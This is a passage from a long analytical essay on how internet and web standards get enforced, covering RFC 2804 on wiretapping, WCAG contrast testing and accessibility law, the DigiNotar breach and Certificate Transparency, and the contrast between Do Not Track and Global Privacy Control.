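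In the resulting policy, RFC 2804, the IETF (2000) decided not to consider requirements for wiretapping when it writes standards. It defined wiretapping as the delivery of information to a third party under four conditions:

1. The sender does not know about the third party.
2. None of the recipients know about the delivery.
3. The sender would normally expect the information to stay private.
4. The third party deliberately targets the sender or a recipient.

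Random monitoring of a large population therefore becomes wiretapping only when someone filters the results for particular people. The definition also applies whether or not a tap is legal.

The IETF's reasons were mostly about security. A wiretap must work without alerting the people it targets, so a system that allows one can at best offer privacy while nobody uses the tap. The designers of an encrypted conference call, for example, would have to prevent the participants from knowing who receives the keys. Supporting wiretaps also makes a system more complex, which raises the risk of accidental flaws even if nobody ever taps a call. The IETF also expected that people would eventually use an effective wiretapping tool illegally.

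The IETF also gave practical reasons. Wiretapping laws vary widely between countries, so it thought a global body was the wrong place to write them into equipment. Existing network tools could already tap unencrypted traffic in many ways, and the IETF saw no engineering way to tap traffic that users had encrypted properly. It took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong, because its members disagreed and nobody can detect the morality of an act "on the wire".

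### Other people design them instead

The IETF's managers had anticipated the main objection. In the message that opened the debate, *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*, they asked whether another standards organisation would do the work if the IETF refused. They also asked whether the IETF might do it better, with stronger security and a reliable way to audit the taps.

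Other organisations did design for wiretapping. Some telephone standards bodies had already added interception features to their standards, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute specifies how a network hands intercepted communications to the authorities. For internet equipment, Cisco, a large maker of routers, designed its own interception architecture. It appeared in the IETF's document series in October 2004 as information, not as a standard, with a note referring readers to RFC 2804 for why such designs are vendor-specific. Its first author was Fred Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it adopted the wiretapping policy. In *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*, a message to network operators, Baker (2005) pointed interested readers to the document. Publishing the design was largely consistent with RFC 2804, which had asked the designers of wiretapping systems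 to publish them so that other people could find the flaws.

After the IETF refused, others wrote the interception interface instead. The refusal still mattered, because a network operator with no legal duty to allow wiretaps could use the IETF's protocols without also installing a wiretapping feature. But the IETF gave up the chance to require audit records in a common design, and left those choices to vendors and to organisations more accustomed to working with the police.

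The IETF's abstention was therefore itself a policy. Clark and colleagues argued that what designers exclude can shape the internet as profoundly as what they include, and the IETF's decision to leave out wiretapping requirements favoured private communication over easy interception. RFC 2804 made this preference fairly clear by also restating the IETF's support for strong encryption. Its claim to take no moral position is defensible, but its technical position predictably helped some groups and hurt others. The security argument doesn't depend on neutrality, because a hidden access point is a weakness even when a court has approved its use.

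The gaps left by standards bodies were filled much faster for wiretapping than for P3P. National laws already required many telephone companies to provide taps, so Cisco had customers for a design that the IETF would not write. No comparable law required commercial websites to keep their P3P privacy codes accurate.

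## Web accessibility and website certificates: standards that outsiders can check, 1999 to 2026

An outsider who doubted a P3P privacy policy could not see what the website did with the data it collected. It is easier to check whether a web page is accessible to disabled people, because the site sends the page itself to every visitor. The W3C first published its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) in May 1999. They cover, for example, whether a screen reader, which reads pages aloud to blind people, can describe a picture or name a button.

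The first version of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) included advice such as "Use clear and simple language". Gian Sampson-Wild, who joined the working group in 2000, recalls in *Testability Costs Too Much* (A List Apart) that critics thought some of the advice too vague to follow. For WCAG 2.0, published in 2008, the group wrote "success criteria" and required each one to be testable. A criterion counted as testable if a known algorithm could decide the result with complete reliability, or if the group believed that at least 80% of knowledgeable people would reach the same conclusion. Each criterion also has a level of A, AA or AAA. Laws usually require A and AA, and few sites attempt AAA.

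### The contrast rule in numbers

At level AA, text of ordinary size needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 against its background. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* gives the formula:

(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 is that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen. Black text on white therefore has a contrast ratio of 1.05 / 0.05 = 21, the highest possible.

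Grey text on white shows how the threshold works. A screen colour has a red, a green and a blue value, each from 0 to 255, and W3C's *Technique G18* explains how to turn them into a luminance. For a grey with all three values at 118:

1. Divide 118 by 255, which gives 0.4627.
2. Add 0.055, divide by 1.055 and raise the result to the power 2.4, which gives 0.1812. (Very dark colours use a simpler formula.)
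3. Multiply the red, green and blue results by 0.2126, 0.7152 and 0.0722 and add them up. In a grey all three are equal and the weights sum to 1, so the luminance is still 0.1812.
4. Compute the ratio: 1.05 / 0.2312 = 4.54. The text passes.

With all three values at 119, the luminance is 0.1845 and the ratio is 4.48, so the text fails. Assessors may not round up, so even 4.499 fails. Hardly anyone could tell the two greys apart by eye, but two assessors who calculate the ratios will always get the same results. They can do this without the site's cooperation or a laboratory like the one that tests smoke alarms.

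The W3C derived the contrast threshold of 4.5 to 1 from older display standards, which recommended 3 to 1 for people with normal vision. People with 20/40 vision, which is typical at about age 80, lose contrast sensitivity by a factor of roughly 1.5, so the W3C multiplied 3 by 1.5. The figures come from research, but someone had to choose which people to protect. People with 20/80 vision would need about 7 to 1, and the W3C put that ratio in level AAA.

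The test also doesn't measure everything that makes text legible. Assessors take the colours from the page's code, so very thin letters can pass even if they look much fainter on the screen. Some people with cognitive disabilities need low contrast, and the W3C lets a site offer it if the visitor can switch to colours that pass.

### Criteria that need human judgement

Many other criteria need human judgement, and the 80% figure was only the working group's expectation. Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper (2012), in *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?*, tested it by asking 25 experienced evaluators to audit four web pages against all 61 criteria. The evaluators almost never reached 80% agreement, and averaged 70 to 75%. Four pages is a small sample, but *Testability and Validity of WCAG 2.0* also found uneven agreement. Evaluators agreed well on whether a page declares its language,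 but not reliably on whether it depends on colour alone to convey information. Non-experts missed about half of the real problems.

Alternative text, the description a screen reader reads aloud in place of an image, shows why people disagree. Sampson-Wild worked on an Australian government site that had a picture under the heading "Business Migrants". Some colleagues wanted no description because the picture conveyed no information, others suggested "Guys chatting at work", and Sampson-Wild recommended a sentence about the wealth of opportunities for business migrants in Victoria. In 2007 the working group answered that its criterion required alternative text to be present, and that it had no criterion for the text's quality because nobody could measure it. Software can easily detect a missing description but may accept a useless one.

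### What the testability rule left out

The group dropped the "clear and simple language" checkpoint in April 2004 because it was not testable. Sampson-Wild proposed dropping the testability rule instead, and cast the only vote against extending that rule to every criterion. The group's chair, Gregg Vanderheiden, also warned that requiring every criterion to be testable would cause trouble, particularly for cognitive accessibility.

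The group had a decent case, since measurable guidelines are easier for lawmakers to adopt and for outsiders to check from a distance, as the American accessibility organisation WebAIM noted in its response to Sampson-Wild. Sampson-Wild replied, in effect, that the group applied the rule inconsistently, because WCAG 2.0 kept words such as "predictable", which are hardly more exact than "clear".

The gap remained in WCAG 2.1, published in 2018. A task force on cognitive accessibility proposed 70 new criteria. The final version included four to six of them, depending on how one counts, and only one was at level AA. W3C's 2020 draft *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* called the testability requirement "a structural barrier" for people whose needs are not strictly testable. It also said that no language has a consistent definition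 of what a lower secondary reading level means for web content.

Participants disagree about how much of this to blame on testability. Seeman (2020), who had worked on the proposals, said that many were more testable than criteria already in WCAG. Other members objected that some proposals applied to too few kinds of content, burdened authors or lacked supporting tools, and three objectors could block a proposal. Seeman said that Microsoft opposed one because it did not suit self-programming routers. In a draft reply to commenters, the W3C working group wrote that "Deferral is not rejection" and that many proposals were not mature enough. In late 2025, Vanderheiden said that cognitive needs were "never excluded", but wanted a new structure that would also show authors methods that cannot be tested or required.

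Testability was therefore one of several filters, but it predictably worked against the same group of people. A pass-or-fail test can check quite well whether a button has the label a blind user needs, but mostly can't check whether a sentence is understandable. Once a law adopts the guidelines, a site can fully meet the legal standard and still be too confusing for some visitors to use.

### From guidelines to legal duties

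WCAG is voluntary, so governments had to create a legal duty to follow it. The European standard EN 301 549 includes the WCAG criteria in its requirements for websites, apps, documents and machines such as ticket dispensers. Its 2021 version uses WCAG 2.1 and supports the EU's Web Accessibility Directive, which covers the public sector. The European Commission requested a revision that would also support the European Accessibility Act, which covers many consumer products and services (Antonucci Rezende, 2026, *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out*).

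The standards bodies published that revision, which moves to WCAG 2.2, on 2 September 2026. According to the Irish National Disability Authority's *EN301549 published* (2026), the Commission is expected to list it in the Official Journal on 16 December 2026, and the 2021 version applies until then. Once listed, the revision will be a harmonised standard, and whatever meets it will be presumed to comply with both laws.

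In the United States, the Justice Department made WCAG 2.1 level AA the standard for state and local governments in 2024, and the health department adopted similar rules for organisations it funds. Both then postponed their deadlines by a year, shortly before the first ones fell due. The US dates below come from the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) and the Department of Health and Human Services' *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026).

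| Who must comply | Date |
|---|---|
| Businesses under the European Accessibility Act | 28 June 2025, with a transition to June 2030 for services already in use |
| US state and local governments with a population of 50,000 or more | 26 April 2027 |
| Smaller US governments and special districts | 26 April 2028 |
| US health department funding recipients with 15 or more employees | 11 May 2027 |
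| Smaller recipients | 10 May 2028 |

The Department of Justice said it had overestimated the staff and technology available to governments, and that generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. It also objected that the 2018 text of WCAG 2.1 links to explanatory pages that the W3C can change without notice. This objection seems weak as a reading of the standard, because the W3C labels its techniques as examples that nobody has to follow. A change could still cause problems for an official who relies on those pages, however. The department may reopen the substance of the rule before the new deadlines. In November 2026, Sims still treated the extended dates as current in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement* (2026).

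European enforcement has begun slowly. *EAA* (Wilson, 2026) describes a case that two French disability associations brought against the supermarket chain Carrefour. Carrefour argued that it met 71% of France's national accessibility criteria, about double its score three years earlier. The court considered whether people could use the site, not how hard the company had tried. In mid-2026 it gave Carrefour six months, until December, to conform, with a penalty for each day after that.

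A similar case against Auchan failed, although an audit had found problems in nine of the 13 areas it covered. The court applied a €250 million revenue threshold from an older French law, and Auchan's revenue was below it. The associations have appealed. The evidence and the criterion were both available, but the outcome depended on whether the law imposed a duty on this company.

The February minutes of the Nordic Accessibility Community Group (2026) report that the Danish authority would take no active enforcement measures until the harmonised standards were in place. According to the group's November notes, a Finnish retailer claimed that an add-on application made its shop accessible, but the regulator checked the site and found faults that the application could not fix. The group also heard, second hand, that a European bank had decided to accept fines instead of doing the accessibility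 work.

### A million home pages

WebAIM runs an automated check on the home pages of the top million websites every year. Its *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports an average of 56.1 errors per page in 2026, up from 51 in 2025. Ott's *This, Still Not for Everyone* (2026) reports that 95.9% of the pages had at least one detectable WCAG failure, down from 97.8% in 2019.

Low contrast was the most common failure, and it rose from 79.1% of home pages in 2025 (WebAIM, 2025) to 83.9% in 2026, with an average of 34 instances per page (Wissiak, *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*). Web designers can check contrast with free tools and fix a failure by choosing a darker grey, so neither a vague rule nor a difficult fix explains why the failure is so common.

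A page counts as failing if it has even one faint label, so the 95.9% sounds somewhat worse than it is. But the software detects only some kinds of failure, so the share of pages that fully conform must be lower than 4.1%. Many of the sites also have no legal duty to follow WCAG. In the 2025 survey, pages on the US government's .gov domain averaged 19.6 errors, while shopping sites averaged 71.2. Legal duties on public bodies may explain part of the difference, but shopping pages also tend to be more complicated, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

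### The DigiNotar breach

A false website certificate is harder to detect than faint text on a web page, which any visitor can see. The real site's owner is best placed to recognise a false certificate but may never see it. A certificate is a signed file that ties a website's name to a cryptographic key, and browsers use it to confirm that they have reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files, and each browser has a list of authorities that it trusts. In 2011, practically any authority on the list could issue a certificate for any site.

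In July 2011 an intruder in the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, created a false certificate for Google's websites. Whoever held it could impersonate Gmail and read people's mail. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not warn the public. The Google certificate became publicly known in late August, when a Gmail user in Iran asked about a warning in Chrome, which had a built-in list of the authorities that Google used. The security firm Fox-IT investigated and counted 531 false certificates. It found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the one for Google.

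Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September. An outside auditor had certified its procedures, much as TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system.

### How a certificate log works

Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google designed Certificate Transparency in response. The IETF published it in June 2013 as RFC 6962, with experimental status. Certificates go into logs that anyone can read. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed receipt that commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. The website then presents the receipt along with its certificate.

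A log has to be append-only, so its operator can add entries but cannot remove or alter old ones without detection. RFC 6962 achieves this with a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes whenever the file does, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same hash.

Suppose a log holds eight certificates, A to H. The log hashes each certificate, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives AB, CD, EF and GH. It pairs those to get ABCD and EFGH, and hashes these two together to get a single value, the root. The operator signs the root. To prove that certificate C is in the log, the operator sends three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. Anyone who has C can then check the claim:

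1. Hash C, and combine the result with D to get CD.
2. Combine AB with CD to get ABCD.
3. Combine ABCD with EFGH to get the root, and compare it with the signed one.

If C were missing from the log, the operator could not find three values that lead to the signed root without breaking the hash function. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of about a billion certificates needs 30 hashes.

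The same structure lets an auditor detect changes to old entries. An auditor who saved the root when the log held only A to D has the value ABCD. The operator now supplies EFGH, and the auditor combines it with ABCD. If the operator had deleted or replaced any of the first four certificates, the result would not match the new root.

A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of a log and show them to different people. The proofs would work within each version, so people could detect the difference only by comparing signed roots. RFC 6962 left the method for doing that to later work. Browsers generally check the signature on a receipt without asking for proof that the certificate is in the log. If the certificate never appears there, the signed receipt is at least evidence against the operator.

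RFC 6962 lets outsiders check only whether a certificate is on the public record, and site owners must judge whether it is legitimate. To detect DigiNotar's certificate for its name this way, Google would have had to search the logs, find the certificate, and know that it had never requested one. The RFC also describes how outsiders monitor and audit the logs, whereas the IETF's later AI Preferences group excluded auditing from its task.

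### Browser makers add the duty and the penalty

RFC 6962 could not force certificate authorities to use the logs, so the requirement came from browser makers. Chrome required logging in 2015 for "extended validation" certificates, for which the authority also checks a company's legal identity, and then for all certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Apple followed later in 2018 and Firefox in 2025. A visitor to a site with an unlogged certificate sees a warning instead of the page, so hardly anyone could use certificates from an authority that refused to log them. Browser makers have never done anything similar for WCAG, and browsers display pages with faint text without a warning.

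An early case came in September 2015, when Google noticed a logged certificate for google.com that it had not requested. The certificate came from Thawte, a brand of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. Symantec explained that employees had created it during testing, and at first reported 23 test certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs. Symantec searched again and reported another 164 for other people's domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. In response, Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

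In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found further improper Symantec certificates in the logs. Google then investigated the partner companies that issued certificates in Symantec's name, and concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise them properly. Google said at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec called this exaggerated and acknowledged 127. Google could use the logs to check which certificates existed, but it relied on audit reports and Symantec's own answers to judge how well Symantec had supervised its partners.

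Google withdrew its trust in Symantec's certificates in stages. From April 2018 Chrome rejected those issued before June 2016, and from October 2018 it rejected all certificates from Symantec's old system. No court or regulator was involved. Google was setting up its own certificate authority at the time, so it was judging a competitor, although Mozilla examined the same evidence in public and also withdrew its trust. Symantec sold its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert, in 2017. Website owners who had done nothing wrong had to replace their certificates.

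## Do Not Track, Global Privacy Control and the dispute over policy in standards, 2009 to 2026

Browser makers could force certificate authorities to use public logs because a browser can refuse a certificate. They have much less control over what a website does with a visitor's data. Since 2009, engineers have designed two signals that let a browser at least make a request. Do Not Track was a request not to follow a person around the web, and most sites ignored it. Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a request not to sell or share the person's data, and several companies have paid more than a million dollars each to settle claims that they ignored such requests. The two signals are technically nearly identical. Each is one short line that the browser adds to its request for a page, either "DNT: 1" or "Sec-GPC: 1".

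### Do Not Track: a signal and a set of duties

The researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built a prototype of Do Not Track for the Firefox browser in 2009, and in 2011 the W3C set up a working group to standardise it. The group wrote one document about the signal and another about the duties of recipients.

*Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) defined the Do Not Track signal. A value of 1 meant the user preferred not to be tracked, 0 meant the user allowed tracking, and no value meant the user had not chosen. A site could reply with a status, for example that it did not track, had the user's consent or was disregarding the request. It could also link to an outside audit of its behaviour, but it did not have to commission one.

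This document left out what a recipient must do. A site would instead name a "compliance regime" that it claimed to follow. The group wrote one such regime itself, set out in *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019).

Suppose a newspaper's page contains an advertisement from another company's server, and the reader's browser sends "DNT: 1". The newspaper is a first party, because the reader meant to visit it. It may record what the reader does on its own site and use that data to choose articles and advertisements, but it may not pass the data to the advertising company. The advertising company is a third party, so it may not connect this visit with the reader's visits to other sites. It may still collect the data it needs to send bills, limit how often the reader sees the same advertisement, detect fraud and repair faults.

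### Disputes over tracking and defaults

Participants argued for years about what "tracking" meant. Privacy advocates wanted limits on collecting data, since users can't see what a company does with it. Advertising companies mostly wanted to keep collecting data and give up only certain uses of it, above all targeted advertising. The final definition covers collecting data about someone's activity across different "contexts", and using or sharing that data outside the context it came from, where a context is everything that one party controls. A company that openly owned dozens of popular sites could therefore follow a reader across all of them without this counting as tracking, but a small advertising firm could not do so across sites owned by others.

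The default setting caused an even more public dispute. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send "DNT: 1" unless the user switched it off. Advertising groups responded that their members did not have to honour a choice made by the browser maker. Roy Fielding of Adobe, who edited the document defining the signal, changed the widely used Apache web server to discard the signal from that browser. Apache's developers later removed the change.

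The final text went against Microsoft by requiring general-purpose browsers to leave the signal unset, though a browser that people chose for its privacy features could turn it on. Fielding and Singer argued that recipients would respect the signal only if they believed a person had set it deliberately, and that the signal alone "does nothing to enhance a user's privacy". Their argument fairly describes a voluntary signal, but it also let the companies that profited from tracking decide what counted as a real choice. Few people change their default settings, so the default largely determined how much tracking advertisers would lose.

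In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected the advertising industry's proposal for the compliance document. In September the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of American trade associations, left, saying the group could not produce a workable standard. The remaining members continued for more than five years. Towards the end, according to W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group*, they tried to show that the Do Not Track signal could manage consent under EU privacy law.

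The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019. Announcing the closure to W3C members, Jia (2019) wrote that "adoption has not proceeded". People inside the W3C disagreed about why. Matthias Schunter, the group's chair, proposed saying that too few W3C members had been willing to implement the standard. Wendy Seltzer of the W3C's staff suggested that websites were the unwilling ones. Seltzer's explanation seems more accurate, because the major browsers already offered a Do Not Track setting, although they had not implemented the whole specification.

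### Global Privacy Control: a signal for an existing law

*Technical Report* (2025) credits the GPC proposal to Ashkan Soltani and Sebastian Zimmeck, who worked with publishers such as *The New York Times*, privacy-minded browser companies such as Brave and Mozilla, and consumer groups. They brought it to the W3C in April 2020, according to the Global Privacy Control website. Some of them knew the earlier failure well, including Justin Brookman, a GPC editor who had co-chaired the Do Not Track group.

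| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Do not track me across contexts | Do not sell or share my data, or use it to target advertising across sites |
| Values | 1, 0 or no signal | 1 or no signal |
| Default | Off in general-purpose browsers | A tool may turn it on for its users |
| Recipient's duties | A separate compliance document | Local law |
| Site's reply | A status, with optional links to audits | An optional file that declares support |

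*Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (Zimmeck, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes a signal designed to work with laws that "render such requests enforceable". Where no law applies, site operators may interpret the signal as they see fit. In a legal guide to the signal, Zucker-Scharff, Brookman and Zimmeck also leave its legal effects to local regulators.

The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, already gave people the right to stop a business from selling their personal information. Regulations issued that August required businesses to accept a browser signal as a request to do so. According to the California Attorney General, the signal has the same effect as clicking a site's "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link. *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) compares GPC to a little robot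 that presses the opt-out button on every site.

A state agency therefore answers many of the questions that the Do Not Track group had fought over. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), which combines existing rules with proposed changes, makes a signal binding if businesses commonly recognise its format and if the tool that sends it makes its purpose clear. For an online shop that sells data, the rules then work as follows:

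- If the shopper has not logged in, the shop must stop selling data linked to that browser and to any profile connected with it, even a profile without a name.
- If the shopper has logged in, the opt-out also covers the account and any offline sales of data.
- If the shopper's account settings allow sales, the signal prevails, though the shop may ask for consent.
- If the same shopper later logs in from a device that sends no signal, the shop may not treat the silence as consent.

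Do Not Track's designers had let recipients interpret silence as they saw fit unless a law said otherwise.

### From Sephora to Hertz

The first well-known penalty came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. Sephora had let other companies put trackers on its site and received services such as better-targeted advertising in return. The Attorney General treated this exchange as a sale, and alleged that Sephora had not disclosed it, had not processed GPC requests, and had not corrected the problem within the 30 days it was given.

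The Attorney General later settled with the health publisher Healthline and with Disney (Duball, *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*). The California Privacy Protection Agency, or CalPrivacy, issued an order against PlayOn Sports, which sells digital tickets for school sports (White & Case), and brought a case against the off-road vehicle maker Polaris (De La Torre, *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*, 2026). In 2026 it also announced fines against Federal Express (CalPrivacy, *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine*) and Hertz (CalPrivacy, *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*).

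| Company | Date | Penalty | Alleged failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Did not process GPC requests |
| Healthline | July 2025 | $1.55 million | Did not honour opt-outs |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Did not apply opt-outs across devices and services |
| PlayOn Sports | March 2026 | $1.10 million | Offered no effective opt-out from trackers |
| FedEx | November 2026 | $2.975 million | Ignored signals and had faulty cookie controls |
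| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986 | Used trackers that ignored signals |
| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million | Did not process signals and made opting out harder |

These are all settlements, so they show what companies will pay to end a case, not how a court would rule. Polaris, for example, neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. The sums are also small for companies as large as Disney and FedEx. An order to stop selling data may cost a company more than the fine. In November 2026 CalPrivacy fined the clothing retailer Filson only $217,987, because Filson could not afford a fine in the millions. But it also ordered Filson to stop all device-based sales of Californians' data to advertising technology companies until it could certify compliance.

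By August 2026 at least five US states required businesses to honour GPC, according to W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026), the record of a technical review. From January 2027 the California Opt Me Out Act requires browsers to offer such a signal, which should make it available to many people who would never install a special tool. On 4 December 2026 CalPrivacy (2026) began a formal process to name GPC in its regulations and to make businesses honour the signal before they load trackers that sell or share data. It will accept comments until 20 January 2027. California has been enforcing respect for GPC even though the signal is still a W3C draft.

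### What an investigator can and cannot see

An investigator can switch the signal on, open a site and record every request the page makes to other companies' servers. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a study of tracking in ten countries, lists three ways for a site to comply with privacy law: making no tracking requests, collecting no data until the visitor consents, or sending the data with a flag that records the visitor's choice. The study measured only whether sites made tracking requests, because outsiders can observe this directly. If a site relies on flags, an outsider sees the data leave and has to trust the recipient to obey the flag.

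CalPrivacy obtained direct evidence against Polaris. In one test, clicking "Decline All" caused the page to send personal information to Meta. De La Torre points out that a test that began after the privacy panel closed could have missed this. Some trackers also caused the visitor's browser to send data to other companies, so the agency counted at least five violations for each affected visit.

Researchers can run similar tests on thousands of sites. In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) called for enforcement, particularly against big publishers. Only 45% of the sites in their data complied in April 2024, according to Reflectiz's *Over Half of Websites Don't Respect User Privacy*. The law had made the signal enforceable, but most sites still did not obey it more than a year and a half after the Sephora settlement.

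Such figures depend on what the researchers count as compliance. Many sites store a short code that records whether a visitor has opted out, and software can read it easily. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) used these codes but called them an imperfect reflection of what sites do. The same problem made P3P's privacy codes unreliable. *PrivAudit* (2026) looked at cookies instead, and found that 43.6% of popular sites that claimed not to sell data still set third-party targeting cookies on the first visit. That study used a language model to read the privacy policies. A cookie also does not prove a sale, because a company may send data to a contractor that works only on its behalf, and outsiders cannot read the contract.

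Commercial auditors also have an interest in the answer. In 2026 the company webXray alleged "industrial-scale noncompliance" with GPC, according to PYMNTS, but Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes that webXray markets its tool to litigators.

The Disney case concerned systems that outsiders mostly can't observe. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the complaint alleged that Disney linked people's devices to target advertising but did not use the same links to carry an opt-out from one device to another. Network traffic from a laptop may look correct while the company still uses data from the same person's television.

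Regulators can demand documents and also order a company to create evidence. FedEx and Hertz must list their trackers and test their opt-outs every quarter, and an officer or director of Polaris must certify compliance each year for three years. As in the PIP case, though, the company produces the evidence itself. Since January 2026, sites must also tell visitors that they have honoured the signal, although Grigsby (2026) found in *GPC Opt Out* that many did so confusingly. An investigator can at least compare that statement with the site's network traffic.

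### Did GPC work because it left policy out?

The law changed between Do Not Track and GPC, so the two cases can't establish that Do Not Track failed because the W3C tried to settle policy, or that GPC succeeded because its designers did not. No American law required sites to obey Do Not Track. A law California passed in 2013 only required them to disclose how they responded to it. When a W3C reviewer asked in October 2026 how GPC differed from Do Not Track, a colleague answered that GPC had a law directly attached to it.

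The difference in scope is also smaller than it looks. The Do Not Track signal document left others to define the duties, so a legislature could have used the signal and ignored the W3C's compliance document. A Berlin court did something similar in 2023 when it ruled against LinkedIn for announcing that it ignored Do Not Track. The court held that the signal could be a valid objection under EU data protection law.

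GPC also contains policy, because its designers took "do not sell or share" from American law. They used a meaning that one state's legislature had already approved, whereas the W3C's Do Not Track group had tried to write one meaning of tracking for the whole world. The W3C's reviewers said they were satisfied with GPC "but with concerns", because the link to specific US laws helps adoption there but may limit it elsewhere. A European version might need a separate signal, because GPC's designers deliberately provided no way to extend the existing one, since many sites would check only for the exact value 1.

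GPC's history is better evidence, because its scope stayed much the same while enforcement increased. Fewer than ten websites had adopted it in February 2021, and more than 385,000 declared support by August 2026. Some of this growth probably came from consent software that switched on support for many customers at once, and declaring support does not show that a site honours any particular request. Still, the signal was narrow from the start, so the growth is hard to attribute to its narrowness.

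### Nottingham's case against deciding policy in standards bodies

Nottingham sees standards bodies as regulators, but he does not think they have the same kind of authority as a government. They have no electorate, and their legitimacy comes from their expertise, fair procedures and whether people choose to use their standards.

Nottingham (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy*, gives four reasons why governments should not hand policy problems to such bodies in advance:

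1. Voluntary adoption shows whether a standard works. If a law requires a standard before anyone has tried it, companies that the law will bind have a reason to fight over the text.
2. Consensus works when participants want roughly the same thing. When their values conflict, the usual result is no consensus.
3. Countries have different policy goals, but internet standards are global.
4. A technical body does not represent the public, so it lacks the legitimacy to settle a contentious public question.

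Do Not Track is a good example of why consensus can be difficult. Engineers could agree on what "1" meant in a message, but they couldn't use technical expertise to decide how much privacy an advertiser should have to respect.

Nottingham recommends that governments wait until a standard has been shown to work, and then add a "configuration layer". This would be a separate body that decides how to meet existing policy goals with existing technology, without setting the goals or designing the technology itself. The European Commission has proposed a forum of this kind for internet security standards. European legislators do not want to cite individual technical documents, and engineers do not want to write regulations.

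California's privacy regulator does a similar job when it specifies what a shop must do after receiving a GPC signal, although the same agency also makes policy. But California's rule about browser signals took effect when hardly any site recognised one, and GPC probably would not have spread among companies that earn money from data if the state had waited for market adoption. Nottingham's advice seems better suited to security features that most parties want than to a signal that costs its recipients revenue.

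### Critics who see power in technical choices

Other scholars doubt that engineers can leave policy to someone else. Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates behaviour much as law does, by making some acts easy and others impossible. Laura DeNardis argued in *Protocol Politics* (2009) that the design of internet protocols distributes power, so it is partly political even when the participants discuss it in technical terms. Clark and colleagues had warned that the designers of a playing field cannot make it neutral.

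Nick Doty, who edited the Do Not Track compliance document, and the legal scholar Deirdre Mulligan examined the W3C's privacy work in 2013, while the Do Not Track group was still meeting. They called such documents "techno-policy standards" and thought engineers, companies and advocates might make good policy together if the process was fair and the right people took part.

Nottingham accepts much of this criticism and borrows Lessig's idea of regulation through architecture, but disagrees with the critics about what a standards body should do once it knows its choices have political effects. Nottingham would have it leave contested values to governments. A critic can reply that this is not always possible. The Do Not Track group had to specify some default, and on, off and a compulsory question would each have favoured somebody. A configuration layer would face the same limit, because it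 can offer only the options engineers have built. Nottingham acknowledges that the technology needs the right options, but GPC offers very few because its signal has only one value.

RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users*, which Nottingham wrote and the IETF's architecture board published in August 2020, advises the IETF to favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. End users here are the people whose activities the protocols support, not the companies that build or operate the equipment. The RFC recommends that engineers look for harm to these people and consult communities outside the IETF, without presuming that engineers already know what is good for users.

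RFC 8890 is a fairly demanding policy, but it has no enforcement mechanism. It also leaves open what to do when users want different things. A reader who dislikes tracking and a reader who wants free, ad-funded news are both end users. Under RFC 8890, a committee should give less weight to the advertiser's profits, but it would still have to choose between the readers.

### Three explanations for unenforced properties

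People who study these cases can blame the standards body's restraint, the lack of a valid measurement, or the interests of the participants.

On the restraint view, a property goes unenforced because the standards body specifies only a mechanism and sets no duties. P3P fits this reasonably well. But the Do Not Track group wrote duties that few companies followed. GPC's designers left the duties to law, and regulators now enforce them. Restraint by a standards body seems to matter mainly when no other authority acts. The IETF's AI Preferences group, which is working on a signal about the use of web content for AI, has had a similar dispute over how much the signal should settle.

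According to the measurement view, standards go unenforced because nobody can prove a failure. This explains why nobody could easily police Do Not Track's limits on what a company did with data on its own servers. It does not explain why most home pages still have faint text, which is easy to measure. The Disney case also shows that officials with legal powers can sometimes pursue a failure that outsiders cannot measure.

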